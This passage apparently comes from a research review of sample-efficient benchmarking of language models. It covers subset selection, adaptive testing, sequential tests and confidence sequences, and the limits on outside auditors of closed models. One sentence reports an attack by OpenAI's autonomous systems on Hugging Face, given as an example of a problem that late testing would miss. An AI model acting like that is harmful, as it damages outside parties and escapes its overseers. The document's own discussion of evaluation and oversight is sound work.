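### Correcting the predictions

The last row of the table is the method that Zhang and colleagues recommend, an adaptation of a technique called augmented inverse propensity weighting. It predicts the new model's result on each item instead of its total score. The evaluator runs the new model on random items and fits a ridge regression that predicts its result on an item from the source models' results on the same item. The regression then supplies a prediction for every item in the benchmark. The estimate is:

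average prediction over all items + average of (actual result − prediction) over the sampled items

The second term estimates how far off the predictions are and adds that amount back.

Suppose a benchmark has four items. The new model would get the first three right and the fourth wrong, so its true score is 75 percent. Predictions based on weaker models are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which average 30 percent. The evaluator can run only two items.

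| Items run | Plain average | Average prediction plus correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 30% + 50% = 80% |
| 1 and 3 | 100% | 30% + 60% = 90% |
| 1 and 4 | 50% | 30% + 20% = 50% |
| 2 and 3 | 100% | 30% + 70% = 100% |
| 2 and 4 | 50% | 30% + 30% = 60% |
| 3 and 4 | 50% | 30% + 40% = 70% |
| Average | 75% | 75% |

The predictions are 45 points too low, but the corrected estimates still average exactly 75 percent. Every item is equally likely to be in the sample, so over many draws the average error on the sampled items equals the average error on all items. The corrected estimates also vary less than the plain averages, with a standard deviation of 17 points instead of 25, because the predictions put the items in roughly the right order. If every prediction had been 0.3, each corrected estimate would have equaled the plain average.

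The argument requires a random sample, so an evaluator can't combine the correction with hand-picked items. It also treats the predictions as fixed in advance, but Zhang and colleagues fit the regression to the same items they use for the correction. This can leave some bias, which vanishes as the sample grows.

For stronger models, the corrected method still beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but by only 13 percent on average. The gain depends on the correlation between predictions and results. With a small sample from a large benchmark, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a quarter and the standard error by 13 percent. Strong models' results are harder to predict from those of weak models, so the correlation falls when the evaluator most needs it. At 200 items the gain shrank to 2 percent, partly because 200 items were a large share of some benchmarks.

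Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no method beats a plain average of twice as many random items, even for similar models. Their own averages don't support this for similar models, where regression on 50 items had an error of 2.9 points and a plain average of 100 items had an error of 3.3. The conclusion is right for stronger models, where a plain average of 100 items had an error of 3.1 points and the corrected method with 50 items had an error of 4.0.

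### BestRand and the error that models share

A random subset that happens to be easy raises nearly every model's score. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences and proposes BestRand, a method that tries to avoid unlucky subsets.

They split the error into a part that all models share and a part specific to each model. Let N be the number of items in the benchmark, k the number in the subset, M the number of models, σ the standard deviation of a model's results across items, and ρ the average correlation between two models' results. The standard deviation of the shared error is:

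√((N − k)/(k(N − 1))) × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

If the models' results were unrelated, ρ would be zero, and the average error across many models would approach zero because a subset that was too easy for some models would be too hard for others. If ρ is positive, the average error never falls below the value obtained by leaving only ρ under the last square root, however many models the evaluator tests. Ling and colleagues found that ρ was generally positive, which they attribute to the models' common architectures and training data, and to training one model on another's outputs.

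Suppose an evaluator draws 100 of 1,000 items and tests many models that are each about 50 percent accurate, with a ρ of 0.3. The shared error has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. In half of all draws, the models' average error is between 3.2 and 3.5 points, which is close to the lowest possible, but in one draw in 20 it exceeds about 5.5 points. An evaluator who keeps using such a subset will misjudge one model after another in the same direction.

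BestRand screens subsets with a few *probe models* before the new model runs:

1. Draw a random pool of items, four times as large as the subset, and run five probe models on it.
2. Calculate each probe model's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random candidate subsets from the pool, and calculate the probe models' scores on each.
4. Keep the candidate on which the probe scores are closest to their pool averages, and run the new model on it.

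Suppose there are only two probe models, and they score 60 and 40 percent on the pool. A candidate subset on which they score 66 and 45 percent is too easy, while one on which they score 61 and 38 percent matches the pool much more closely. Step 3 needs no further queries because the probe models have already answered every item in the pool.

The new model's estimate is its plain average on the chosen subset, so it doesn't rely on a learned rule that could fail when the model is unusually strong. Screening can remove only the part of the shared error that shows up in the probe models' results. If those results explain three-quarters of the variance in item difficulty, a perfect match would halve the shared error and leave the error specific to each model unchanged.

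Ling and colleagues compared BestRand with random subsets and earlier methods on 70 benchmarks. With 10 percent of the items, the average errors in percentage points were as follows:

| Method | 44 text benchmarks | 16 multimodal benchmarks | 10 agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.17 | 2.94 | 5.48 |
| BestRand | 2.67 | 2.61 | 4.82 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.26 | 2.88 | 5.96 |
| Anchor Points | 6.78 | 6.66 | 7.84 |

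The improvement over random subsets is 11 to 16 percent. Agent benchmarks have the largest errors partly because many are small; a tenth of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks is nine tasks. Doubling the sample reduces error more than screening it does, since random subsets with 20 percent of the items had an error of 2.11 points on text benchmarks and 3.65 on agent benchmarks.

BestRand does more to prevent bad draws. Ling and colleagues counted how often an error was worse than the random method's average, or fell in the range of its worst 30 percent. BestRand had such errors about half as often as random subsets, tinyBenchmarks and a related method called ZipBench. It also kept its advantage on stronger models when the weaker models were used as probes. With 20 percent of the items, its error was 1.74 points, compared with 2.02 for random subsets and 2.46 for tinyBenchmarks.

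BestRand ranks models almost no better than random subsets do. Across the text benchmarks, its rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.904 with 10 percent of the items, compared with 0.903 for random subsets. An error that raises every model's score by the same amount does not change their order. BestRand is therefore useful to someone who needs the score itself, for instance to compare it with a threshold.

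### Why the studies disagree

tinyBenchmarks clearly beats random sampling in two of these studies and loses to it on text benchmarks in the other. The table gives average errors in percentage points, excluding the tests that deliberately used stronger models. The studies used different benchmarks and subset sizes, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Method | Zhang and colleagues: 63 or more source models | Bowyer and colleagues: 30 | Ling and colleagues, text: 5 |
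|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Best method in the study | 2.7 (regression on the best of 10,000 random subsets) | 1.5 (mRMR with kernel ridge regression) | 2.7 (BestRand) |

The number of source models explains much of the difference. Five models are too few to estimate several properties of every item or to form reliable clusters. When Ling and colleagues repeated their comparison on 12 text benchmarks with up to 1,000 source models, the best learning methods performed about as well as BestRand. Bowyer and colleagues saw a similar effect at a smaller scale. With 15 source models, tinyBenchmarks had lower errors than mRMR, which needed about 30 to do better.

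A second cause is the prediction step. Anchor Points' poor results, which look like a failure of selection, are at least partly due to the weighted average it normally uses for prediction. Bowyer and colleagues kept its chosen items, replaced the weighted average with kernel ridge regression, and got much better predictions. The same change also improved predictions for tinyBenchmarks. A learned prediction method needs enough data, though. SparseEval, which Ling and colleagues also tested, trains a small neural network to turn subset results into a score. With five source models, its average error on text benchmarks was nearly 12 points even when it used half of all items.

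Selection still seems to matter somewhat when every method has a good prediction step. With kernel ridge regression, mRMR had an error of 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for the best of 10,000 random subsets. This qualifies Zhang and colleagues' view that selection is a minor matter, although they did not test mRMR. Ling and colleagues did not compare BestRand with mRMR, regression on random items or the corrected predictions, so their tables only show it ahead of weaker methods.

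The tested model's similarity to the source models matters more than both of these causes. Regression methods go from best to worst when the new model is much stronger than the source models, which the evaluator may not know beforehand. Choosing items at random gives some protection, because if the new model's plain average is higher than the scores of nearly all source models, the evaluator can discard the regression and use the plain average or the corrected prediction instead. The evaluator can't do this with a subset chosen by mRMR, because its plain average doesn't estimate the full score.

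### The cost of the source results

These comparisons include only the new model's queries, not those needed to run the source models. A method reduces the total number of queries only if it saves more on new models than the source models required.

The table covers the case where no results exist yet and every model costs the same to run. It compares each method with a random subset large enough to give the same average error. On text benchmarks, for example, BestRand with 10 percent of the items is about as accurate as a random subset with 13.5 percent. This saves 3.5 percent of a full run per new model, but first requires running five probe models on 40 percent of the items, which is equivalent to two full runs.

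| Method | Outlay, in full runs of the benchmark | New models needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| BestRand, 10% of items | 2 | about 57 |
| mRMR with kernel ridge regression, 10% of items | 30 | about 177 |
| tinyBenchmarks, 100 MMLU items | about 300 | over 10,000 |

An evaluator with a few models to test would do better to spend the money on a larger random subset. Cheap probe models make BestRand less expensive, but Ling and colleagues found that using only low-scoring probes gave worse results than spreading the probes evenly over the range of scores.

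Choosing items by the wording of the questions would avoid the need for earlier models' results. Ling and colleagues tried four such methods, which look for prompts that are varied or cover the benchmark's topics. The resulting subsets often had much larger errors than random ones.

Earlier models' results use none of the query budget if someone else has already collected them. tinyBenchmarks and the main tests of mRMR took their source results from public leaderboards, and the corrected predictions can use the same records. A private benchmark, or one that is only a few weeks old, may have no such records, and a plain random subset is then the natural choice.

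## Choosing each question in turn and stopping early

An evaluator who sees each answer as it arrives can also save queries by choosing the next item based on the answers so far and by stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Choosing items well depends on earlier models' results, while stopping early needs only a rule that accounts for checking the results repeatedly.

### Adaptive testing

Some computerized exams give harder questions to candidates who are doing well. For a language model, this *adaptive testing* works as follows:

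1. Start with a guess at the model's ability, such as the average of earlier models.
2. Run the item that would reveal most about a model of that ability.
3. Update the estimate and return to step 2.

Step 2 relies on item response theory, with item properties estimated from source models. If P is the model's predicted chance of success and α is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, the item's *Fisher information* is:

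α²P(1−P)

The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. An item with an α of 2 has an information of 1 if the model has an even chance of getting it right, but only about 0.08 if the model has a 98 percent chance. An item with an α of 0.5 has an information of at most 0.0625, so it takes at least 16 of them to match one item with an α of 2 that the model has an even chance of getting right.

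Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested this method on six models, each at 61 to 94 training checkpoints. They estimated the item properties from 102 other models. They checked how well a result on one benchmark predicted a model's rank on another benchmark of the same ability. The table shows how many places the predicted rank was off by, on average.

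| Items | Random items, plain accuracy | Random items, ability estimate | Adaptive items, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement came from scoring the answers with item response theory, which also works on random items. Choosing the items adaptively mattered more for keeping scores steady during training. With 100 items, a model's score moved up and down by 17.8 times its net gain when the items were random, and by 6.1 times when they were adaptive. Adaptive testing also avoided faulty items, since an item with a wrong answer key rarely separates strong models from weak ones. A set of 100 random MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabeled items on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set.

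The method works less well for a model better than all the source models. It soon reaches the items that no source model solved, and the source models' results don't show which of those are harder. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the item properties regularly. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety tests.

Ability is measured on its own scale, so an evaluator who wants a percentage has to convert it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, made this conversion using item properties from about 3,000 models. Their tests ran for at least 30 items, then stopped once the standard error of the ability estimate fell to 0.1.

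| Benchmark | Adaptive items | Average error in accuracy | Error with 100 random items, also converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (commonsense) | 70 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 48 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 41 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

Adaptive testing was about as accurate as testing on 100 random items and used 30 to 59 percent fewer queries. On WinoGrande, however, the conversion seems to have made the estimate worse. A plain average of 70 random items has an average error of 3.8 points for a model that is 80 percent accurate, and at most 4.8 points for any model. On HellaSwag, adaptive testing was far better than a plain average of 41 random items, which would be off by about 5 points at 80 percent accuracy.

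The errors also grew for newer models. On a science benchmark, the average error rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points when Li and colleagues estimated the item properties from models released before May 2024 and tested later ones.

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extended adaptive testing to graded tasks such as summaries and translations. The researchers ranked four models at a time on five benchmarks, using 17 other models to estimate item difficulty. Ranking four models took an average of 87 items in total, about 2 percent of a full evaluation. The rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.75 with the full ranking, compared with 0.62 for the same number of random items. Of the six pairs that four models form, the adaptive method misordered 0.75 on average and random sampling 1.1.

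A fixed set of the most informative items came close, with a τ of 0.71, but it was much less reliable for models from families not used in the calibration. On TruthfulQA, it ranked those models in roughly reverse order, while the adaptive method still did fairly well.

The 2 percent figure doesn't include running the calibration models on every question. Balkır and colleagues estimate that an evaluator has to test about 70 new models before the savings make up for those runs.

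### Why a plain average of chosen items is biased

Adaptive testing gives strong models hard items and weak models easy ones, so both may get about half of their items right. The plain average is then a poor estimate of accuracy.

Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, and a model would answer 90 percent of the easy items and 50 percent of the hard ones correctly. Its accuracy on the whole benchmark is 82 percent. An evaluator who learns more from hard items might use them for half the queries. The average score would then be 70 percent, and more queries in the same proportion would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 82 percent.

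Weighting the results, as in importance sampling, corrects this. Easy items are 80 percent of the benchmark but 50 percent of the queries, so each easy result counts 1.6 times and each hard one 0.4 times. The expected score is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, which is 82 percent again. In general, if a benchmark has N items and the evaluator draws an item with probability q, that item's result gets a weight of 1/(Nq).

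Weighting can correct the average only if every item has some chance of selection. Hofmann and colleagues always run the most informative item, which gives every other item a probability of zero, so weighting can't correct their average. The accuracy of their estimate therefore depends on the item-response formula behind it. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because an item with a tenth of its normal chance of selection counts ten times as much when selected, and one surprising answer can then change the score a lot.

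### Factorized Active Querying

Wu and colleagues combine adaptive choice with weighting in a method they call Factorized Active Querying, or FAQ:

1. From earlier results, give each model a short list of numbers u and each item a list v, so that 1/(1 + e^(−u·v)) predicts the chance that the model gets the item right. (Here u·v is the sum of the products of the two lists.) This is the *factor model*.
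2. Start the new model with the average u of the earlier models.
3. Calculate a selection probability q for every item, draw one item accordingly, and run it.
4. Use the result to make one estimate of the model's accuracy.
5. Update u and return to step 3. When the budget runs out, average the estimates from all the rounds.

At first, the selection probabilities favour items that reveal most about u. Later they favour items whose results are hard to predict, in proportion to √(p(1−p)), where p is the predicted chance of success. An item with a 50 percent chance of success then comes up about five times as often as one with a 99 percent chance. If the predictions were right, this rule would give the smallest possible variance. The method also spreads a small share of the probability, 5 percent by default, evenly over all items, so that no item's weight can exceed 20.

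The estimate in step 4 is:

average prediction over all N items + (result − prediction)/(Nq)

Suppose the predictions for 100 items average 70 percent. The evaluator draws an item that had a 2 percent chance of selection and a predicted success rate of 60 percent. If the model gets it right, the round's estimate is 0.70 + 0.40/2, or 90 percent. If the model gets it wrong, the estimate is 40 percent. Estimates from single rounds vary widely, but on average the second term cancels the prediction errors, as in the correction Zhang and colleagues recommend for random subsets. Bad predictions therefore widen the confidence interval but don't bias the score.

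Wu and colleagues calculate the width of the interval from the spread of the rounds. This approximation applies to large samples with a budget fixed in advance. In tests on 2,200 models, the intervals contained the true score close to 95 percent of the time, falling short by less than one point at the smallest budgets. They were no less reliable for newer or stronger models, which is an advantage over the regression methods that fail on strong models.

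With complete results from 2,200 earlier models, FAQ had four to five times the effective sample size of uniform sampling. On MMLU-Pro, the paper's uniform baseline would need about 7,500 queries to match the interval width that FAQ reached with 1,500.

However, that baseline is weaker than an ordinary random subset. According to the formula in the paper, the baseline includes each item independently with the same probability, then divides the number of right answers by the planned sample size. The actual sample size varies, which adds noise. For a model with 40 percent accuracy, the baseline's variance is about 1.7 times that of a random subset of fixed size. An ordinary subset also gains precision as it covers more of the benchmark. After allowing for both effects, roughly 3,500 ordinary random items would match FAQ's 1,500, so the saving is a little over twofold. That is still better than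 most methods that choose a subset in advance, and FAQ also gives a valid interval.

The gain from FAQ depends on the historical data. When 12 to 42 percent of the earlier results were available, FAQ clearly beat the best alternative in the study, but with 0.1 percent its advantage was small. Wu and colleagues also tried FAQ on GPQA without any earlier results on its items, guessing each item's properties from similar MMLU-Pro questions. The effective sample size was then at most 1.32 times that of the uniform baseline. For a model with 30 percent accuracy, an ordinary random subset has an effective sample size about 1.4 times that of the same baseline, so FAQ may have been no better. The evaluator also tunes FAQ's settings on other models, which takes additional queries.

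### Why repeated looks need a different test

Running an ordinary significance test after every batch and stopping at the first significant result produces far too many false positives.

Suppose two models are equally good. The evaluator tests the difference at the 5 percent level after 500 items and, if it isn't significant, again after 1,000. The first test gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. In another 3.3 percent of cases, only the second test gives one, so the overall false positive rate is 8.3 percent. The second test adds less than five points because half of its data were already used in the first.

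| Equally spaced looks at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

An evaluator with unlimited items and patience would eventually find a significant difference between any two equally good models.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s for quality control in factories. His *sequential probability ratio test* compares two specific hypotheses after every result. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's success rate is 50 or 60 percent, with a 5 percent chance of error either way. The evaluator keeps a running ratio:

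probability of the results so far at 60 percent / their probability at 50 percent

The ratio starts at 1. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each wrong answer by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Let α and β be the two permitted error rates. The evaluator concludes that the rate is 60 percent if the ratio reaches (1−β)/α, here 19, and that it is 50 percent if the ratio falls to β/(1−α), here 1/19. Until then, the evaluator keeps asking questions. The test can end after 14 questions if every answer is wrong, or after 17 if every answer is right.

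A fixed sample needs 266 items for this decision. The average for Wald's test depends on the true rate.

| True success rate | Average items | Saving against 266 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29 | 89% |
| 50% | 130 | 51% |
| 55% | 213 | 20% |
| 60% | 130 | 51% |
| 80% | 29 | 89% |

The sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest items on average of any test with the same error rates when a model's ability is at either of the two hypothesised levels. It saves even more items when the model is far above or below both levels. This is useful for capability thresholds because the evaluator doesn't have to know beforehand that a model is far from the threshold.

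These are averages, and a single test can be much longer. Roughly one test in ten goes past 266 items when the true rate is 50 or 60 percent, and more than a quarter do when it is 55 percent. An evaluator with a hard limit on queries should therefore decide in advance what to do if a test reaches that limit without a verdict.

The questions must also come in random order. If the easy ones come first, a weak model can reach the upper boundary before it is given a hard one.

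### Confidence sequences

Wald's test is used to decide between two chosen rates. A *confidence sequence* instead gives a range for the accuracy after every item. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a sequence of confidence intervals that is valid at all sample sizes at once. If the evaluator calculates an ordinary 95 percent interval after every item, the chance that all of them contain the true value is much lower than 95 percent. With a 95 percent confidence sequence, that chance is at least 95 percent, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains. The evaluator can therefore check the range after every answer and stop at any point.

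One way to construct a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a candidate value. To test an accuracy of 50 percent, the gambler starts with one dollar and always bets a fifth of the current total, at even odds, that the next answer will be right. A right answer multiplies the money by 1.2 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.8, as in Wald's ratio. If the accuracy is 50 percent, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore reject 50 percent if the gambler reaches 20 dollars. The evaluator repeats this for every candidate accuracy, with bets suited to each, and the values not rejected form the confidence sequence. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same rule for language models, rejecting a hypothesis once the evidence reaches 1/α.

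A common type of confidence sequence is about 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary interval, even when the evaluator tunes it for the planned sample size. For a five-point margin at 50 percent accuracy, it needs about 920 items instead of 384. Someone who only wants that margin should calculate the sample size beforehand and use an ordinary interval. A confidence sequence is worth the extra items when the result might settle a decision early, or when nobody can say in advance how long the test will run.

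Combining early stopping with adaptive item choice can cancel some of the gain. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used FAQ's factor model to build confidence sequences for simulated benchmarks. No selection rule was best in every case, and uniform sampling was often competitive with the adaptive rules. This is partly because results from items with a tiny chance of selection carry huge weights. The bets used to build the confidence sequence must then be small, so that one surprising result can't wipe out the accumulated winnings, and evidence builds up slowly. Hsu and Shekhar also found that the intervals shrank more slowly when the new model differed from the earlier ones.

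*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, so the evaluator's reason for stopping doesn't change it. But this property doesn't limit how often such conclusions would be wrong over many evaluations, as an agreed 5 percent error rate does. The paper also warns that its stopping rule may be invalid if items are chosen adaptively or the model changes during the test.

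### A sequential fairness audit

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) uses a version of Wald's test for an auditor who can only query a system and see its decisions. The systems were small neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. One fairness criterion, *statistical parity*, compares the shares of men and of women for whom the system predicts a high income. The other, *equal opportunity*, makes the same comparison among people who actually earn more than $50,000. A system complies if the two shares differ by at most five percentage points.

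Many pairs of rates comply and many others don't, so the auditor can't simply compare two fixed hypotheses. Instead, after each query, the auditor finds the non-compliant pair and the compliant pair that best fit the data, and divides the first pair's likelihood by the second's. The auditor reports a violation if the ratio reaches 16 and compliance if it falls to about 0.21. These limits come from Wald's formula with error rates of 5 and 20 percent. If the ratio reaches neither limit within 4,000 queries, or before the pool of people runs out, the audit is inconclusive.

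The table gives the results for one network on each of two sets of census data, with 20 audits per row.

| Data and criterion | True gap | Average queries | Correct verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, statistical parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| ACS, statistical parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| ACS, equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

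When the violation was large, the audit used 95 percent fewer queries than the full 4,000. Near the tolerance, it saved much less and often reached no verdict. A fixed sample gave the right verdict 95 to 100 percent of the time in all these cases, but in the last row it included all 3,362 people in the pool, so it couldn't be wrong.

The stopping limits are also less reliable than Wald's. His guarantee requires two hypotheses fixed in advance, but this method picks the best-fitting rates after seeing the data, so Pitsiorlas and colleagues claim no exact error rates. For a second network that complied with equal opportunity, 2 of the 20 audits wrongly reported a violation, but 20 audits are too few to tell whether the true rate of false reports exceeds 5 percent. An auditor who needs a firm guarantee could use the betting approach, which *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) had already proposed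 for fairness tests.

Audits sometimes needed fewer queries when the auditor could see the network's raw score instead of its yes-or-no decision. On the ACS data, the parity audit took 708 queries with raw scores and 2,349 without them. However, the raw-score version tests for a gap in average scores, and a system can have a large gap in scores but a small one in decisions. For equal opportunity, raw scores did not consistently reduce the number of queries.

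### Searching for the best model

Someone who wants to find the best of many models can save queries by using fewer on the weak ones. Suppose there are 20 candidates and a budget of 5,000 queries. An equal split gives each model 250 items. The evaluator could instead run all 20 on 100 items, keep the top five, and give those another 600 each. If the models disagree on 20 percent of items, the standard error of the difference between two finalists falls from 2.8 points to 1.7. However, the best model could score poorly in the first round by chance and be eliminated.

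More flexible methods treat the models like slot machines with unknown payouts, which statisticians call a *multi-armed bandit* problem. One of them, UCB-E, always tests the model with the highest value of:

score so far + √(a/n)

Here n is the number of items the model has answered, and a sets how strongly the search favours models that have answered few items. With a = 1, a model that scores 70 percent on 640 items gets a value of 0.74. One that scores 66 percent on 64 items gets 0.785, so the search tests it next. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) uses a similar approach to rank models when the order at the top matters most. Its method first runs every model on the same few items, because early scores are too unstable to guide the search.

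Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, added predictions to UCB-E. Their method, PULSE, uses a factor model to predict each model's results on the items it hasn't answered, then corrects the predictions much as FAQ does. They searched for the best of 1,000 models on MMLU-Pro and on a mixture of five other benchmarks, where the top model led by one to three points. The budget was at most 540,800 queries, under 5 percent of the 12 million needed for a full evaluation on MMLU-Pro.

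PULSE needed up to 46 percent fewer queries than UCB-E to find the best model 95 percent of the time. A version that used the predictions without correcting them did worse than UCB-E without predictions. The factor model had learned from about 2,200 older models, so this reduction also depends on having many earlier results.

This kind of search underestimates the losing models' accuracy on average, because a model that starts badly by chance gets few further items and its score has little opportunity to recover. Part of the winner's lead is probably luck, so an evaluator who wants to publish the winner's accuracy will get a fairer figure from a fresh random sample.

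Balkır and colleagues use a stopping rule designed for a full ranking. Their method stops testing a pair of neighbouring models once it reaches 95 percent confidence in their order, and it reports the pair as tied if the budget runs out first. Compared with giving every model as many items as the most-tested one, this saved 32 percent of the items and lowered τ only from 0.78 to 0.75. Of the pairs it ordered, 99 percent were correct, but it declared about half of all pairs tied, compared with a quarter under a full evaluation. When a pair needs more data, the method tends to test the cheaper model, which raised the cost saving to 39 percent.

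The 95 percent applies to each pair separately, so with five models, the chance of at least one wrong order among the four neighbouring pairs could reach about 18 percent. Balkır and colleagues warn that correcting for this might remove much of the saving.

### Batches, rate limits and preregistration

An evaluator who chooses the next question or decides whether to stop after each answer has to wait for that answer first. The wait hardly matters for short questions, but an agent may need two hours for a task. A Wald test that takes 130 such tasks one after another would last almost 11 days, while an evaluator with enough machines could run a fixed sample of 266 tasks at the same time and finish in two hours. Providers may also charge less for large batches that they process overnight.

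Checking the results after each batch is a reasonable compromise. In one design from clinical trials, researchers test at the 1.6 percent level after each of five equal batches, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent. For 80 percent power, the largest possible sample is about 23 percent bigger than a fixed one, but the test will usually stop well before that if the difference is large. PULSE works in batches of 64 items. Wu and colleagues leave a batched version of FAQ to future work.

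Rate limits can favour either an adaptive or a fixed test. If a provider allows 50 queries a day, waiting for each answer before choosing the next question adds no delay, and stopping early may save days. But the provider may change the model during a test that runs for weeks, so the early and late answers may come from different systems. An auditor who has access for a single afternoon may have to send all the questions at once.

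Preregistration means publishing the test plan before seeing any results. The plan for an adaptive test can fix the algorithm, the item properties, the random seed and the stopping rule, but not the list of items, because that depends on the model's answers. Two models will usually answer different items, so the evaluator can't use McNemar's test to compare them. Balkır and colleagues add that developers might train on the items the method is known to select often.

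If the developer and the auditor have to agree on the questions beforehand, the auditor can't choose each question based on earlier answers, but can still stop early. They can agree on a random order, a stopping rule and a maximum number of questions, and the auditor can then stop partway down the list.

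## What outside auditors of closed models can and cannot query

The developer of a *closed model* keeps its weights, or learned parameters, private, so outsiders can normally reach the model only by sending it queries over the internet. The usual sample-size formulas assume that an evaluator can choose items freely and get an answer to every one, but an outside auditor may be unable to do either. The developer sets the price of a query and the number allowed per day, may block some questions, and may restrict what the auditor publishes. A high price or a low daily limit only makes the sample smaller, whereas blocking questions changes what the sample represents, which a larger budget can't fix.

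### Price, rate limits and deadlines

If each attempt at an item costs c dollars and the budget is C, the auditor can afford C/c attempts. With one attempt per item, the margin of error on a score is:

1.96√(p(1−p)c/C)

On a fixed budget, an attempt that costs a hundred times as much makes the margin ten times as wide. Agents are expensive because one attempt can take a long series of requests, each of which may include the record of all earlier steps. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent attempts across nine benchmarks, or $1.84 each. At that price, a five-point margin costs about $700 and a one-point margin about $17,700, provided there are enough different tasks. At $50 an attempt, which is possible for very long tasks, a five-point margin costs $19,200.

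Developers often cover these costs. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, such as direct payment or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that companies have supplied access and tokens. An auditor who relies on free tokens can run only as many attempts as the developer will fund.

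Rate limits restrict evaluations of agents more than evaluations that use short questions. A limit of 50 requests a day allows 1,500 requests in 30 days. If each request is a separate question, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. If an agent makes 100 requests per task, the 1,500 requests cover 15 attempts, and the margin is about 25 points.

A short testing window increases chance error less than one might expect. An auditor who can run ten agents at once on two-hour tasks gets 840 attempts in a week. If getting the tools to work takes the first three days, 480 attempts remain, and the margin of error grows only from 3.4 to 4.5 points. Losing time to improve prompts and tools is more serious, because the auditor may end up with a precise estimate of how the model performs with a poor set-up.

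The timing of the window also determines which version of a model the auditor sees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before its public release. By then the developer may have been using earlier versions internally for months. Apollo argues that the problem behind an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, arose much too early in development for such tests to have caught it. By that argument, more queries to the final version would not have helped.

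### Terms of service and safe harbours

An auditor testing whether a model helps with crimes has to ask it for such help, which the developer's terms of service may forbid. If the developer bans the account after 150 of 400 planned items, the margin of error grows from 4.9 to 8 percentage points, assuming the items were in random order. An auditor who had left the most dangerous questions until last would have no results on them.

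Fear of a ban can also distort a sample. A researcher who depends on an account for other work may leave out the riskiest questions, and readers may never find out. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that developers' terms and enforcement discourage good-faith safety research. They propose a legal safe harbour, in which a developer promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing problems, and a technical safe harbour, in which it also promises not to suspend their accounts.

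A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted organisations could vet applicants, or that developers could run a transparent appeals process for suspended accounts. They consider the developers' own research access programmes a poor substitute because the developer chooses who takes part.

The safe harbour proposal has been only partly adopted. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing promise for security researchers to cover academic research on model safety, though the promise's exact scope remained unclear. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer to a full safe harbour. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators to whom they have given access under the Code. The evaluators must meet conditions such as not endangering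 public safety and following a disclosure policy that normally delays publication by no more than 30 business days. It is unclear whether researchers who use ordinary accounts and have not been selected by a developer benefit.

### When a filter blocks some of the items

Many developers put a filter in front of a model to block questions that look dangerous. Suppose the filter blocks 10 percent of a benchmark's items, and the model gets 70 percent of the others right. The answered items contribute 0.9 × 70, or 63 points, to the score on the full benchmark. The blocked items could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so without the filter the model would score between 63 and 73 percent, and a larger sample would not narrow that range.

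The table adds chance error to both ends of that range, using 95 percent limits.

| Items drawn, including blocked ones | Possible score without the filter |
|---|---|
| 100 | 53.5% to 81.7% |
| 400 | 58.3% to 77.4% |
| 1,600 | 60.6% to 75.2% |
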